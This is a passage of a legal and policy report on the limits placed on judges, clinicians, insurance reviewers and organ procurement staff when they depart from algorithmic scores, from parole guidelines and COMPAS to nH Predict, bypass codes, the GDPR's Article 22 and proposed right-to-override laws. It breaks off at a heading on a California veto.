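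This was a clear use of private information, since the score reflected neither incident. Iuteri objected that even if a court had convicted him of both acts, he would have been released much sooner under the guidelines. The Second Circuit refused to speculate about that and upheld the decision because it was "not irrational". The commission needed a reason to depart from the guidelines, but the length of the delay did not have to match the strength of the reason. Iuteri lost under a rule that required good cause, while Green won a new hearing under one that requires only reasons, largely because the judges reviewing Green's case looked more closely.

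In *Brach* and similar cases, federal judges in Connecticut had held it irrational for the commission to go above the range because of a fact it had already used to select the range, since that would count the fact twice. The Second Circuit did not decide whether this was right, because the commission had considered the assault and the prostitution only after working out Iuteri's range.

Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onward. It also repealed the 1976 provisions, but they continued to apply to prisoners sentenced under the old system.

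### Florida's stricter cause requirement

Florida had a stricter rule for detaining children before trial. Under its 1999 statute, a judge who chose a placement more restrictive than the risk assessment instrument indicated "shall state, in writing, clear and convincing reasons for such placement". The rule did not apply to judges who chose a less restrictive placement.

*JJ v. Fryer* (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2000) concerned a 13-year-old arrested as a passenger in a stolen car. He scored 7 points for the charge and 1 for two earlier misdemeanors, which allowed home detention but not secure detention. His mother told the judge that her son might do something worse if he got away with it. The judge said he would "aggravate his score points" and ordered 21 days of secure detention.

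The appeal court ordered the boy's release. Only the officials who prepared the instrument could add points for aggravating facts, and the form capped these at 3, too few to place him in secure detention. The judge could depart from the result but could not change the score to get the result he wanted. The evidence did not justify a departure either, because the score already included the misdemeanors, and a general fear that leniency leads to crime was not evidence about this child. Banks also have to watch for staff changing a score to get the result they want when they adjust an applicant's income.

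The Florida court also refused to accept a transcript of the hearing in place of written reasons, because it thought the legislature wanted judges to slow down and depart less often. It noted that the statute demanded clear and convincing *reasons* rather than clear and convincing *evidence*. An appeal court normally defers to a trial judge's view of the evidence, but it can decide for itself whether a reason is weighty enough. The court therefore reviewed the decision afresh, and said that deferential review would severely weaken the law. The federal parole test also required a sufficient reason on paper, but the appeal judges in Iuteri's case asked only whether the commission's decision was irrational.

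### Proving the facts in New York's sex offender registry

New York's sex offender registry adds a burden of proof. A state board drew up the points table, the prosecutor and defendant argue over the points, and a judge decides the total. A total of 110 or more makes level three presumptive, 75 to 105 means level two, and up to 70 means level one.

In *People v. Gillotti*, prosecutors sought 50 points that the board had not assigned to a man convicted over child pornography. They wanted the points because of the number of children in the images and because the children were strangers to him. The New York Court of Appeals held that the wording of the guidelines allowed points on both grounds, although the board itself had warned of anomalous results.

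| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Three or more victims | 30 |
| A victim aged ten or under | 30 |
| Victims who were strangers | 20 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 15 |
| Release without supervision | 15 |
| **Total** | **110** |

The man is presumptively in level three. Without the 50 disputed points he would have 60 and be in level one.

The New York case *People v Sanchez* requires an offender who wants a level lower than three to identify a mitigating circumstance that the guidelines have "not adequately taken into account", either in kind or in degree. His lawyer might argue that the points for victims who are strangers suit an offender who seeks out victims in person, and offer an expert evaluation showing that he has never tried to contact a child. He must then prove the underlying facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not. If he succeeds,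 the judge considers all the circumstances and decides whether level three overstates his danger and his risk of reoffending.

A defendant needs less proof to establish a fact that supports lowering his level than prosecutors need to establish one that supports raising it. If the judge thinks it 60 percent likely that the defendant has never tried to contact a child, the defendant has proved that fact. Now suppose he had only 60 points and prosecutors wanted to raise him to level two because he had secretly tried to meet a child. A 60 percent likelihood would not be enough, because prosecutors need clear and convincing evidence, which courts often describe as making a fact highly probable.

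Before *Gillotti*, New York's intermediate appeal courts disagreed about whether a defendant seeking a lower level also had to meet the higher standard. In *Gillotti*, the New York Court of Appeals chose the lower standard. It reasoned that the legislature had placed an exceptional burden on prosecutors in order to protect defendants' liberty, and that this was no reason to impose the same burden on defendants.

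The change did not help Gillotti. After the New York Court of Appeals returned his case, the intermediate court applied the easier standard and again affirmed level three. A standard of proof matters when the parties dispute facts, but it does little for a defendant whose facts are undisputed if the judge thinks the guidelines already account for them or simply declines to depart. The Court of Appeals still regards departures as "the exception, not the rule", a phrase it repeated in *People v Howard*.

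A judge can also keep the presumptive level with little explanation, even though a defendant has to argue for a departure under a precise test. In *People v. Diaz* (2016), a defendant complained that the hearing court had not followed the three steps. New York's Appellate Division found no authority requiring a judge to explain how she had considered them.

### Federal sentencing before and after Booker

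The federal sentencing guidelines began with a cause requirement that later became a reasons requirement. They took effect in 1987 and form a grid of 43 offense levels and six criminal history categories. A judge starts with a level for the crime, adjusts it for facts such as the quantity of drugs, adds up points for past sentences to find the category, and reads a range of months from the cell where the level and category meet. Congress originally made the range binding unless the judge found a circumstance "of a kind, or to a degree, not adequately taken into consideration" by the commission that wrote the guidelines. New York's registry test uses almost the same words.

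The Supreme Court ended this in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute it, which together with his criminal history gave a guideline range of 210 to 262 months. The judge then found, by a preponderance of the evidence, that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to between 360 months and life, and the judge imposed 30 years. The Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, because a jury has to find, or the defendant has to admit, any fact other than a prior conviction that raises the maximum sentence the law allows.

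The Court could have required juries to find all such facts. Instead, a different majority struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding, which left them advisory. The constitutional problem therefore came from requiring judges to follow the guidelines. A risk score would raise the same problem if it forced a judge to impose a longer sentence based on facts no jury had found, but not if the judge were free to reject the score.

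Judges must still calculate the range correctly and consider it, and section 3553(c) of title 18 requires them to state their reasons in open court. For a sentence outside the range, they must give "the specific reason for the imposition of a sentence different from that described", both aloud and on a written form. A sentence within the range requires less explanation. If the range spans more than 24 months, the judge must explain why she chose a particular point in it. But in *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court accepted a brief explanation in an ordinary case and let appeal courts presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable.

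Appeal courts may not presume that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable. Brian Gall had sold ecstasy as a student, left the conspiracy on his own initiative and built a law-abiding life before prosecutors charged him. His range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation. The appeal court reversed, holding that so large a departure required extraordinary circumstances. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court restored the probation. It rejected that requirement, along with any formula that ties the strength of the justification to the percentage by which a judge departs. Appeal courts must apply the same deferential standard to every sentence, though they may expect a stronger justification for a major departure than for a minor one. Iuteri could not rely on a similar principle when the parole commission multiplied his time in prison.

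A judge may depart because she disagrees with the guidelines themselves. The Court allowed this in *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), where the judge objected to treating one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder. When the guidelines were binding, that objection would not have justified a departure, because the commission had clearly considered the issue. In November 2025 the commission removed most of the manual's list of grounds for departure, which judges had been using less and less. Judges now reach the same results by weighing the general purposes of sentencing in the statute.

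### Explaining reliance on a score

Wisconsin places a burden on judges who use a score. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of being the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the ratings when ruling out probation and sentencing him to six years in prison.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that he could not test the accuracy of COMPAS, a risk assessment instrument, because its workings were a trade secret, and that a forecast based on groups denied him an individual sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in a sentence. A judge who uses the scores must explain the other factors that independently support the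 sentence. The report containing the scores must also include a warning that, among other limits, they identify groups of high-risk offenders rather than particular high-risk individuals, and that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

Under this rule, a judge who agrees with a high score cannot justify a sentence by citing the score alone. However, complying with the rule does not show whether the score changed the decision, because the seriousness of a crime and the offender's record will support a wide range of sentences on their own. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed it without COMPAS.

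### China's reported duty to explain

In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. The newspaper drew on an article by Xu Jianfeng, who headed the information center of China's Supreme People's Court. Such a duty would be far broader than New Jersey's, which covers only pretrial release.

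The Supreme People's Court's own December 2022 opinion on judicial AI contains no such duty. It forbids AI to decide cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes, and allows courts to use its results only as a reference for trial work or for supervising it. Judges remain responsible for their judgments and may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time, which is hard to reconcile with a general duty to justify ignoring it. But the opinion also encourages software that warns when a judgment deviates from comparable ones. A judge who expects such a warning to reach her superiors may feel pressure to conform even though no rule requires her to give reasons.

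The newspaper's account may stem from rules on similar cases. Since 2020 the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for comparable past cases in certain categories of dispute. If a party relies on one of the court's official "guiding cases", the judge must state in the judgment whether she followed it and why. In May 2024 the court adopted rules for a national case database, which judges must search when hearing cases. If a party relies on a case from the database, the judge must respond to that in her reasoning. Software often does the searching, so a judge may have to explain why she did not follow a case that a computer found. But this duty arises because a party cited the case, whether or not any software recommended it.

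## What limits clinicians and coverage reviewers in rejecting a computer's advice?

A hospital doctor can usually dismiss a drug warning with a click or two. A nurse who disagrees with a sepsis alert may need a doctor's approval, and the staff who find recipients for donated organs have almost no authority to depart from the computer's ranking of patients. These formal limits come from software, hospital protocols or regulations.

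Informal limits leave the authority to override in place but make it risky or difficult to use. An insurer may judge staff by how closely they match a prediction, a hospital may track each doctor's override rate, or staff may have no time during a shift to question an alert. These limits are harder to document than formal ones because the evidence is mostly in appraisals and internal messages. Performance targets can also push people toward overriding, as they may have done in organ allocation.

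### Drug-order alerts

Doctors in most American hospitals order drugs through software that checks each order against the patient's record. If a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, the software warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. It finds the pair in a table of drug interactions, which the hospital has usually licensed from a commercial supplier.

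If the alert is a soft stop, the doctor can cancel the order or continue with it. Some soft stops require her to pick a reason code before continuing, such as "will monitor", "patient has tolerated this before" or "benefit outweighs risk". A hard stop blocks the order until she changes it or someone else, often a pharmacist, approves it. Either way, a pharmacist normally checks the order afterwards and may phone her about it.

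A soft stop with a reason code requires the doctor only to give a reason, since she can continue whichever code she picks. A hard stop requires someone else to accept her judgment before she can continue. Hospitals use hard stops sparingly because a patient sometimes needs the blocked drug, and waiting for approval can delay treatment.

Doctors override most of the alerts they see. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found override rates from 49 to 96 percent. Poly and colleagues found almost the same range in a 2020 review. Nanji and colleagues reported a rate of 53 percent for outpatient prescriptions in 2014 and 73 percent for several common types of inpatient alert in 2018. Federal probation officers, by comparison, overrode 9 percent of their risk assessments.

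The comparison exaggerates how often doctors ignore the software. If a doctor keeps a patient on ibuprofen but orders extra blood tests, the hospital records an override, even though she acted on the warning. Alerts also appear only when the software detects a possible problem, whereas a probation officer receives a score for everyone.

Many alerts are of little use to doctors. A supplier has reason to list every pair of drugs that might harm someone, since it could be blamed for an omission. The software may not consider that a patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Allergy lists cause similar trouble when they record an upset stomach from decades ago as an allergy. In Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study, doctors overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts.

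Suppose a hospital's doctors receive 1,000 alerts a week, and 50 of them should lead to a changed order. Reading every alert properly, at 20 seconds each, takes more than five and a half hours. Dismissing every alert, at two seconds each, takes about half an hour and is the right decision 95 percent of the time, but it misses all 50 important warnings.

Requiring a reason code does little to limit overrides. "Will monitor" fits almost any order, so a busy doctor can pick it every time without reading the alert. If 950 overrides are sensible and 50 are dangerous, the hospital may have the same explanation on record for all of them. A New Jersey judge's explanation for a release may at least reach an appeal court, but a doctor may enter dozens of reasons a day that nobody will read.

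Repetition seems to make the problem worse. In 2017 Ancker and colleagues reported that primary care clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit, and less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. These reminders were about care a patient was due rather than drug warnings, but the clinicians had the same reason to stop reading them.

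A hospital can monitor overrides by doctor or by alert. Showing doctors how their override rates compare with their colleagues' puts informal pressure on them to accept more alerts, including useless ones. Monitoring by alert can reveal that nearly every doctor overrides the same warning, which the hospital can then remove or narrow.

### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can kill within hours, so hospitals use software to look for early signs. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, describes a patient whose heart rate rises over six hours from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125. A model can combine that trend with a slight fever, the nurse's typed notes and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention. The nurse may therefore receive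 an alert based on facts she has not seen, while having information about the patient that the model lacks.

When the model's score passes a threshold, the software alerts the nurse, and the hospital's protocol sets out her next steps. She may have to draw blood for tests, call a doctor and start fluids under a standing order that a doctor approved in advance for all such patients. Under this kind of protocol, she can follow the alert on her own authority but needs someone else's agreement to depart from it.

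The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukemia. She thought the alert was wrong, because leukemia can produce blood counts that resemble an infection. The hospital's rules let her override it if a doctor agreed, but she said she could face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood for testing, although this carried some risk of infection, and the tests did not find sepsis.

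In 2025 the Associated Press reported a more dangerous case, in which a computer flagged a patient of Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, for sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid, but Hart saw that the patient was on dialysis. A large dose can harm people whose kidneys have failed, because they cannot easily get rid of extra fluid. A supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. The patient got a slower infusion only because a doctor nearby stepped in.

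Both cases come from nurses who objected to the alerts, and Beebe was also a union representative. The cases show how an approval rule can work, but not how often it stops a nurse who is right or one who would have missed a real case of sepsis. Hart's case is the stronger evidence against such rules, because the fact that mattered was easy to check and his supervisor still told him to follow the protocol. The doctor's intervention also shows that the outcome can depend on whether a doctor is available. If the only doctor on a night shift is busy with another patient, a nurse may find it quicker to carry out an order she disagrees with than to get permission not to.

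Hospitals have their own reasons to discourage staff from rejecting a computer's advice. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, measures how reliably hospitals complete certain steps for severe sepsis, including blood tests and antibiotics, within a few hours. A nurse who waits for more evidence may lower the hospital's score, even if the nurse is right about the patient.

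Unions and hospitals disagree about how much pressure nurses face. A 2026 California bill would protect health workers who override AI. Its author wrote, without giving figures, that employers pressure them to defer to systems that may be wrong, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). Hospital and physician groups opposed the bill as too broad, arguing that it would burden tools that have worked for years, such as medication alerts and clinical scores, and leave clinicians less time with patients. The committee also notes that letters opposing the bill described AI as best used to support licensed professionals. The unions would agree that the tools should work that way, but this does not address a nurse's complaint that her supervisor overruled her.

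Some nurses cannot find anyone with the authority to override a computer's decision. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opens with a nurse called Susan who has asked not to work a particular shift. She spends a week looking for someone on staff who can override the AI scheduling system, fails, and comes to work. Susan is a fictional composite of experiences that real nurses described, so her story cannot show how common the problem is. It also concerns her hours rather than a patient's treatment. But it describes a limit that can exist without a written rule. A hospital may allow overrides in principle but give the necessary access to a manager whom nobody on the ward can reach.

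Wells and Park also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool is wrong. A nurse then has to guess which choice is safer for her. If the only written instruction is to respond to the alert, following the alert will usually look safer.

### Rehabilitation stays and nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that provides Medicare benefits. When a member leaves hospital for rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, the plan decides how long to keep paying. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, has used a tool called nH Predict, made by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool estimates how long the stay will last by comparing the patient with past patients.

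A care coordinator then follows the patient's progress during the stay and makes recommendations about further care. A medical director, a physician working for the insurer, reviews the case before the plan ends coverage. The plan must give the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, normally at least two days before payment stops, and the patient can ask an independent organization for a quick review. At any point before the notice, the coordinator or the medical director could decide that the patient needs more time than nH Predict estimated.

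The federal rule favors coverage reviewers who reject an algorithm's prediction. Since January 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has required plans to decide whether care is necessary from the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. The following month, CMS told insurers that they may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. If an algorithm such as nH Predict estimates 17 days and the patient still cannot climb the stairs to her home on day 17, the reviewer has to consider her condition that day. CMS does not require a special reason for continuing to pay.

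A performance target could remove much of that freedom. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed UnitedHealth managers setting a goal for clinical staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected.

For a single patient with a projected stay of 17 days, 1 percent is about four hours, so one extra day would miss the goal. If managers applied the goal to a coordinator's whole caseload, it would work more like an override budget. Fifty patients with an average projection of 18 days have 900 projected days in total, which allows nine extra days. A coordinator who gave one patient ten extra days would exceed the allowance unless another patient left early. Either way, she would have a reason to consider her own figures in a decision that the Medicare rule requires her to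 base on the patient.

A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said the tool does not make coverage decisions and serves as a guide to the care a patient may need, Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth says it decides coverage by CMS criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The formal procedure could work that way even if the reported target existed, because a target affects how people apply the criteria.

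The dispute is now before a federal court in Minnesota, in a proposed class action that patients' families began in 2023. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims in 2025 because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. These concern UnitedHealth's coverage documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The families say the company used AI instead. The court is therefore not directly deciding whether UnitedHealth broke the Medicare rule on individual circumstances.

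UnitedHealth wanted discovery to begin only with whether it had used nH Predict in place of physician medical directors for the named patients. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) and gave the families access to much broader evidence. The company must produce documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it "to supplant physician decision-making", but it does not have to hand over the source code or the data.

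The order also requires UnitedHealth to produce records that could reveal informal pressure. These cover performance evaluations, pay and discipline since November 2017 for post-acute care coordinators, including medical directors who make recommendations. The court considered changes in incentives or discipline directly relevant if they followed the company's adoption of the tool. The records could show whether coordinators who kept patients longer than predicted lost pay or received warnings, which a physician's signature on every denial would not reveal.

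The same order cites a 2024 Senate staff report finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is limited evidence about the tool, because post-acute claims include stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where, according to a company declaration, naviHealth does not use nH Predict. The company could also have changed its staffing or review policies at the same time.

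*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the families until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class. Under that schedule, the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defense about the premiums its members had paid (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

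### Offering organs out of sequence

Organ allocation has stricter formal limits than hospital alerts or insurance coverage. A regional nonprofit called an organ procurement organization (OPO) finds recipients for organs from deceased donors in its area. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national policy for ranking candidates. For each organ, software applies this policy to the waiting list and produces a ranked list called a match run. For a kidney, the ranking depends on waiting time, medical urgency, distance, immune compatibility and how long the patient is likely to survive after a transplant.

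The organ procurement organization (OPO) offers the organ to the transplant program of the first patient on the list. If the program declines, the OPO moves to the next patient. When the OPO skips a patient without making an offer, it enters a bypass code to record why. In *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), lists five codes that identify an organ as allocated out of sequence.

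| Code | Recorded reason for skipping a patient |
|---|---|
| 861 | Operational reason at the OPO |
| 862 | Donor medical urgency |
| 863 | No offer because of an attempt at expedited placement |
| 887 | Not offered, expedited placement |
| 799 | Other (specify) |

Entering a code does not give an organ procurement organization (OPO) permission to skip anyone. According to HRSA's *Staying Compliant*, an OPO must follow the match run unless an approved variance applies, and none is approved for expedited placement. An OPO that enters code 863 may be documenting its own violation. For a drug alert, by contrast, the software requires only that the doctor enter a reason code.

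Federal regulations contain an exception for organs that would otherwise be wasted, but it is for transplant programs. For example, if the intended patient has developed a fever by the time a kidney arrives, the program may transplant it into another suitable patient. Under the Health Resources and Services Administration's interpretation, an organ procurement organization cannot use the exception to make offers out of sequence, even for a kidney that many programs have already turned down.

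OPOs often left the ranking despite these rules. Research by Liyanage and colleagues, which CMS cites in a rule it proposed in January 2026, found that out-of-sequence kidney placements rose from under 3 percent before March 2021, when the OPTN changed its kidney policy, to nearly 20 percent by the end of 2023. Practice varied widely among OPOs. Three placed no kidneys out of sequence from 2021 through 2023, while one placed 239 of 556 kidneys, or 43 percent, that way. Five OPOs accounted for 29 percent of out-of-sequence kidneys nationwide, although they procured only 14 percent of deceased donors' kidneys.

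The new policy gave OPOs a practical reason to skip people. It replaced local distribution areas with a circle of 250 miles around the donor's hospital, so staff had to contact more programs about each kidney. Another study that CMS cites found that kidneys spent 1.7 hours longer in cold storage under the new policy. A kidney deteriorates in storage, and an OPO may place it sooner by going straight to a large program known to accept difficult organs.

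OPOs also have to meet performance targets. CMS sorts their service areas into three tiers by donation and transplant results. An OPO in the lowest tier can lose its certification, and one in the middle tier has to compete for its area. CMS also encourages OPOs to recover more medically complex organs, then judges them partly on whether transplant programs accept those organs. UNOS, the nonprofit that long ran the transplant network, warned in its *CMS-3409-P Public Comment Response* (2026) that this combination may increase the pressure to allocate organs out of sequence. The targets may therefore encourage OPOs to depart from a ranking, unlike the alleged target at UnitedHealth, which would have discouraged staff from departing from a prediction.

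HRSA rejects the argument that skipping patients saves organs, because the share of organs going unused has risen along with out-of-sequence allocation, and OPOs that allocate more organs out of sequence tend to have more go unused. For kidneys, the unused share rose from 21 percent before the 2021 policy to 26 percent after it. But an OPO that recovers many hard-to-place kidneys could have high rates of both, because it fails to place some and rushes to place the rest out of sequence. UNOS also attributes part of the increase in unused kidneys to OPOs recovering more organs than programs were willing to transplant. The correlation shows that out-of-sequence offers have not solved the problem, but not how many more kidneys would have gone unused without them.

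The evidence on "open offers" is more troubling for the organ procurement organizations (OPOs). In an open offer, the OPO lets a transplant program choose which of its patients will get a kidney, instead of offering it to a named patient. Liyanage and colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of out-of-sequence placements were open offers, though they had to infer this from patterns in the data. In 68 percent of apparent open offers, the program passed over its own highest-ranked patient. Speed alone does not explain that choice, since the kidney was already going to that hospital. The surgeon might have had a medical reason, such as matching an older kidney to an older patient, but might also have preferred a patient who was easier to treat.

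Large programs benefited most from out-of-sequence allocation, which supplied 21.6 percent of kidney transplants at programs performing 250 to 500 transplants a year and 4.3 percent at those performing fewer than 50. A patient's chance of being skipped may therefore have depended partly on where she was registered.

Federal officials began to tighten enforcement in February 2025, when HRSA directed the OPTN to plan an audit of "other, specify" codes and refer high rates of use to its standards committee. HRSA later announced that each use of such a code would need a documented justification. An OPO would then have to write more to use a vague code, which removes the main attraction of choosing one.

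In August 2025 the health department launched a public dashboard that tracks transplants that skip patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. Such monitoring puts pressure on OPOs without changing what they may do. But the figures depend on bypass codes, so a high count could include some placements that broke no rule. When the OPTN argued that some out-of-sequence allocation complied with its policies, HRSA replied in June 2025 that compliance did not matter for the working definition, which only counts those codes.

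The count can also miss departures. In December 2025 HRSA raised concerns about a practice that Mid-America Transplant, an OPO, had described. When a program accepts an organ for one patient and then decides to give it to a backup candidate, the OPO typically changes the first patient's "yes" in the computer system to a "no". The record then suggests that the program turned the organ down, when it actually chose someone else.

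Stronger oversight seems to have reduced out-of-sequence allocation. At its April 2026 meeting, the OPTN's board heard that early data showed a decline since 2025. In its summary, the board credits increased oversight but gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the decline was or whether more kidneys went unused as a result.

The board's working group has also proposed an expedited pathway for kidneys that meet set criteria for being hard to place. OPOs could then move those kidneys quickly under a rule instead of skipping patients and explaining it afterwards. The criteria would need to be narrow enough that OPOs could not use the pathway for ordinary kidneys. In April, parts of the wider reform were still in development or on hold. CMS asked for comments on out-of-sequence allocation in its January proposal, and in March it projected that it would issue the final OPO rule in late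 2026.

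## Which laws protect the freedom to override?

Some laws work against judgment-acceptance rules. The European Union restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, which gives institutions a reason to leave their staff real authority. One of its newer laws also protects certain staff who use that authority. American efforts have concentrated on medicine. A bill in Congress would let clinicians reject an algorithm's output on their own judgment. California's legislature passed a related protection in 2026, but the governor vetoed it and signed a weaker law.

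### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorizes it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

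The right in Article 22 belongs to the borrower rather than the loan officer, so it protects overrides only indirectly. A bank that wants to stay outside the article has to give someone a real part in the decision. European data protection authorities warned in guidelines finalized in 2018 that a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

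The EU's Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its general method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had made no decision, since the lender chooses whether to lend. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low.

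The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the lender counted as making a decision. The applicant could not then demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give one because it did not know the weights.

The stricter the limit on overriding, therefore, the more likely a "recommendation" is to count in law as an automated decision. Suppose three lenders buy the same score and use the same cut-off. The first lets analysts approve any low scorer if they write down why, and they approve 30 in every 100. The second requires a listed ground and a manager's signature, and 3 in 100 are approved. The third allows no exceptions, so its refusals are automated even if an analyst signs every letter. The second lender's practice is close to that of the German banks, while the first can plausibly argue that its analysts decide. The court set no percentage, so the exact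 threshold is unclear. The bureau's legal position also depends on its customers' override rules, which it may never have seen.

Whether a person considers every refusal also depends on which decisions analysts may override. If they may only refuse applicants who pass, the computer alone refuses everyone below the cut-off. But a person considers every refusal if analysts may only approve low scorers and they look at each low scorer's file.

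A strict rule on overrides is only evidence of how much a lender relies on a score. Analysts who are free to override but never do could bring their bank within the SCHUFA test through automation bias alone. But a low override rate may also mean that analysts checked each file carefully and found the score was right, though a bank with a strict rule will have more trouble proving this.

Article 22 does not outlaw strict rules either. A lender that qualifies for the contract exception can forbid its analysts to depart from the score, as long as it offers human intervention afterwards by someone exempt from the ban.

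In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A lender could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The change would weaken the incentive to involve staff at the start but keep the right to human intervention. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already replaced its version of Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so the official's actual authority again matters.

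### Protecting the person who oversees the system

Article 14(4)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. High-risk uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, triaging emergency patients and helping judges apply the law to the facts. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

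Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act clearly forbids conditions on overriding. Article 14 applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 26 leaves organizations free to arrange their own oversight. A lender could probably require an analyst to give a written reason, and perhaps to get a manager's signature if the manager was one of the assigned overseers. A complete ban on overriding would be hard to defend, because then nobody could reverse an output. Neither article specifically protects an employee who loses her job for overriding the system.

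These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The Platform Work Directive protects employees who override automated decisions, but it covers companies that organise work such as deliveries and rides through an app, not banks or hospitals. A platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated systems, and those staff must have authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss them, discipline them or subject them to "other adverse treatment" for doing this work. For example, if a faulty phone signal causes software to flag a courier for fraud, the platform may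 not punish an overseer for clearing him. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

### The Right to Override Act

The U.S. *Right to Override Act* (2025) would go further for health care. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on October 9, 2025, and it went to the Senate's health committee. It covers software that includes tools applying clinical guidelines as well as models trained on data, and it defines an override broadly, as "making a decision contrary to such output". It would protect nurses, doctors and licensed staff who make coverage decisions for an insurer, such as a medical director reviewing a prediction from nH Predict.

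The bill requires an employer's policy to let a clinician override an output "in a timely manner" if she judges at the time that overriding is appropriate for the patient, or if the law requires it. She does not have to show that she was right, or that most of her colleagues would have agreed. This is almost the opposite of a cause requirement, and it would be hard to reconcile with a rule that a nurse needs a doctor's agreement to dismiss a sepsis alert.

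A hospital would still have one good argument for keeping such a rule, which is that the bill protects only clinicians acting within their scope of practice (what their license allows them to do). Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse whose dialysis patient was due a large dose of fluid, could say he was exercising a nurse's judgment. His hospital might answer that changing the treatment is a doctor's decision, and the bill does not settle which of them would be right.

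The U.S. Senate bill would forbid employers to punish an override that meets this standard. Its long list of banned punishments includes dismissal, a harder work schedule and a poor performance review, so it would cover much of the informal pressure on clinicians. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for a repeat. Workers could also sue, even if they had signed an agreement to take disputes to arbitration. The bill would not protect clinicians from malpractice claims, so a nurse could still lose in court if her override harmed a patient.

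The bill also restricts how employers handle "override data", which it defines as any data related to following or departing from an output. An employer's policy must prohibit sharing such data about a named clinician or a group small enough for a reader to identify its members. This rule would make UnitedHealth's reported target for rehabilitation stays difficult to enforce, because managers would need figures for each coordinator.

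### California's veto

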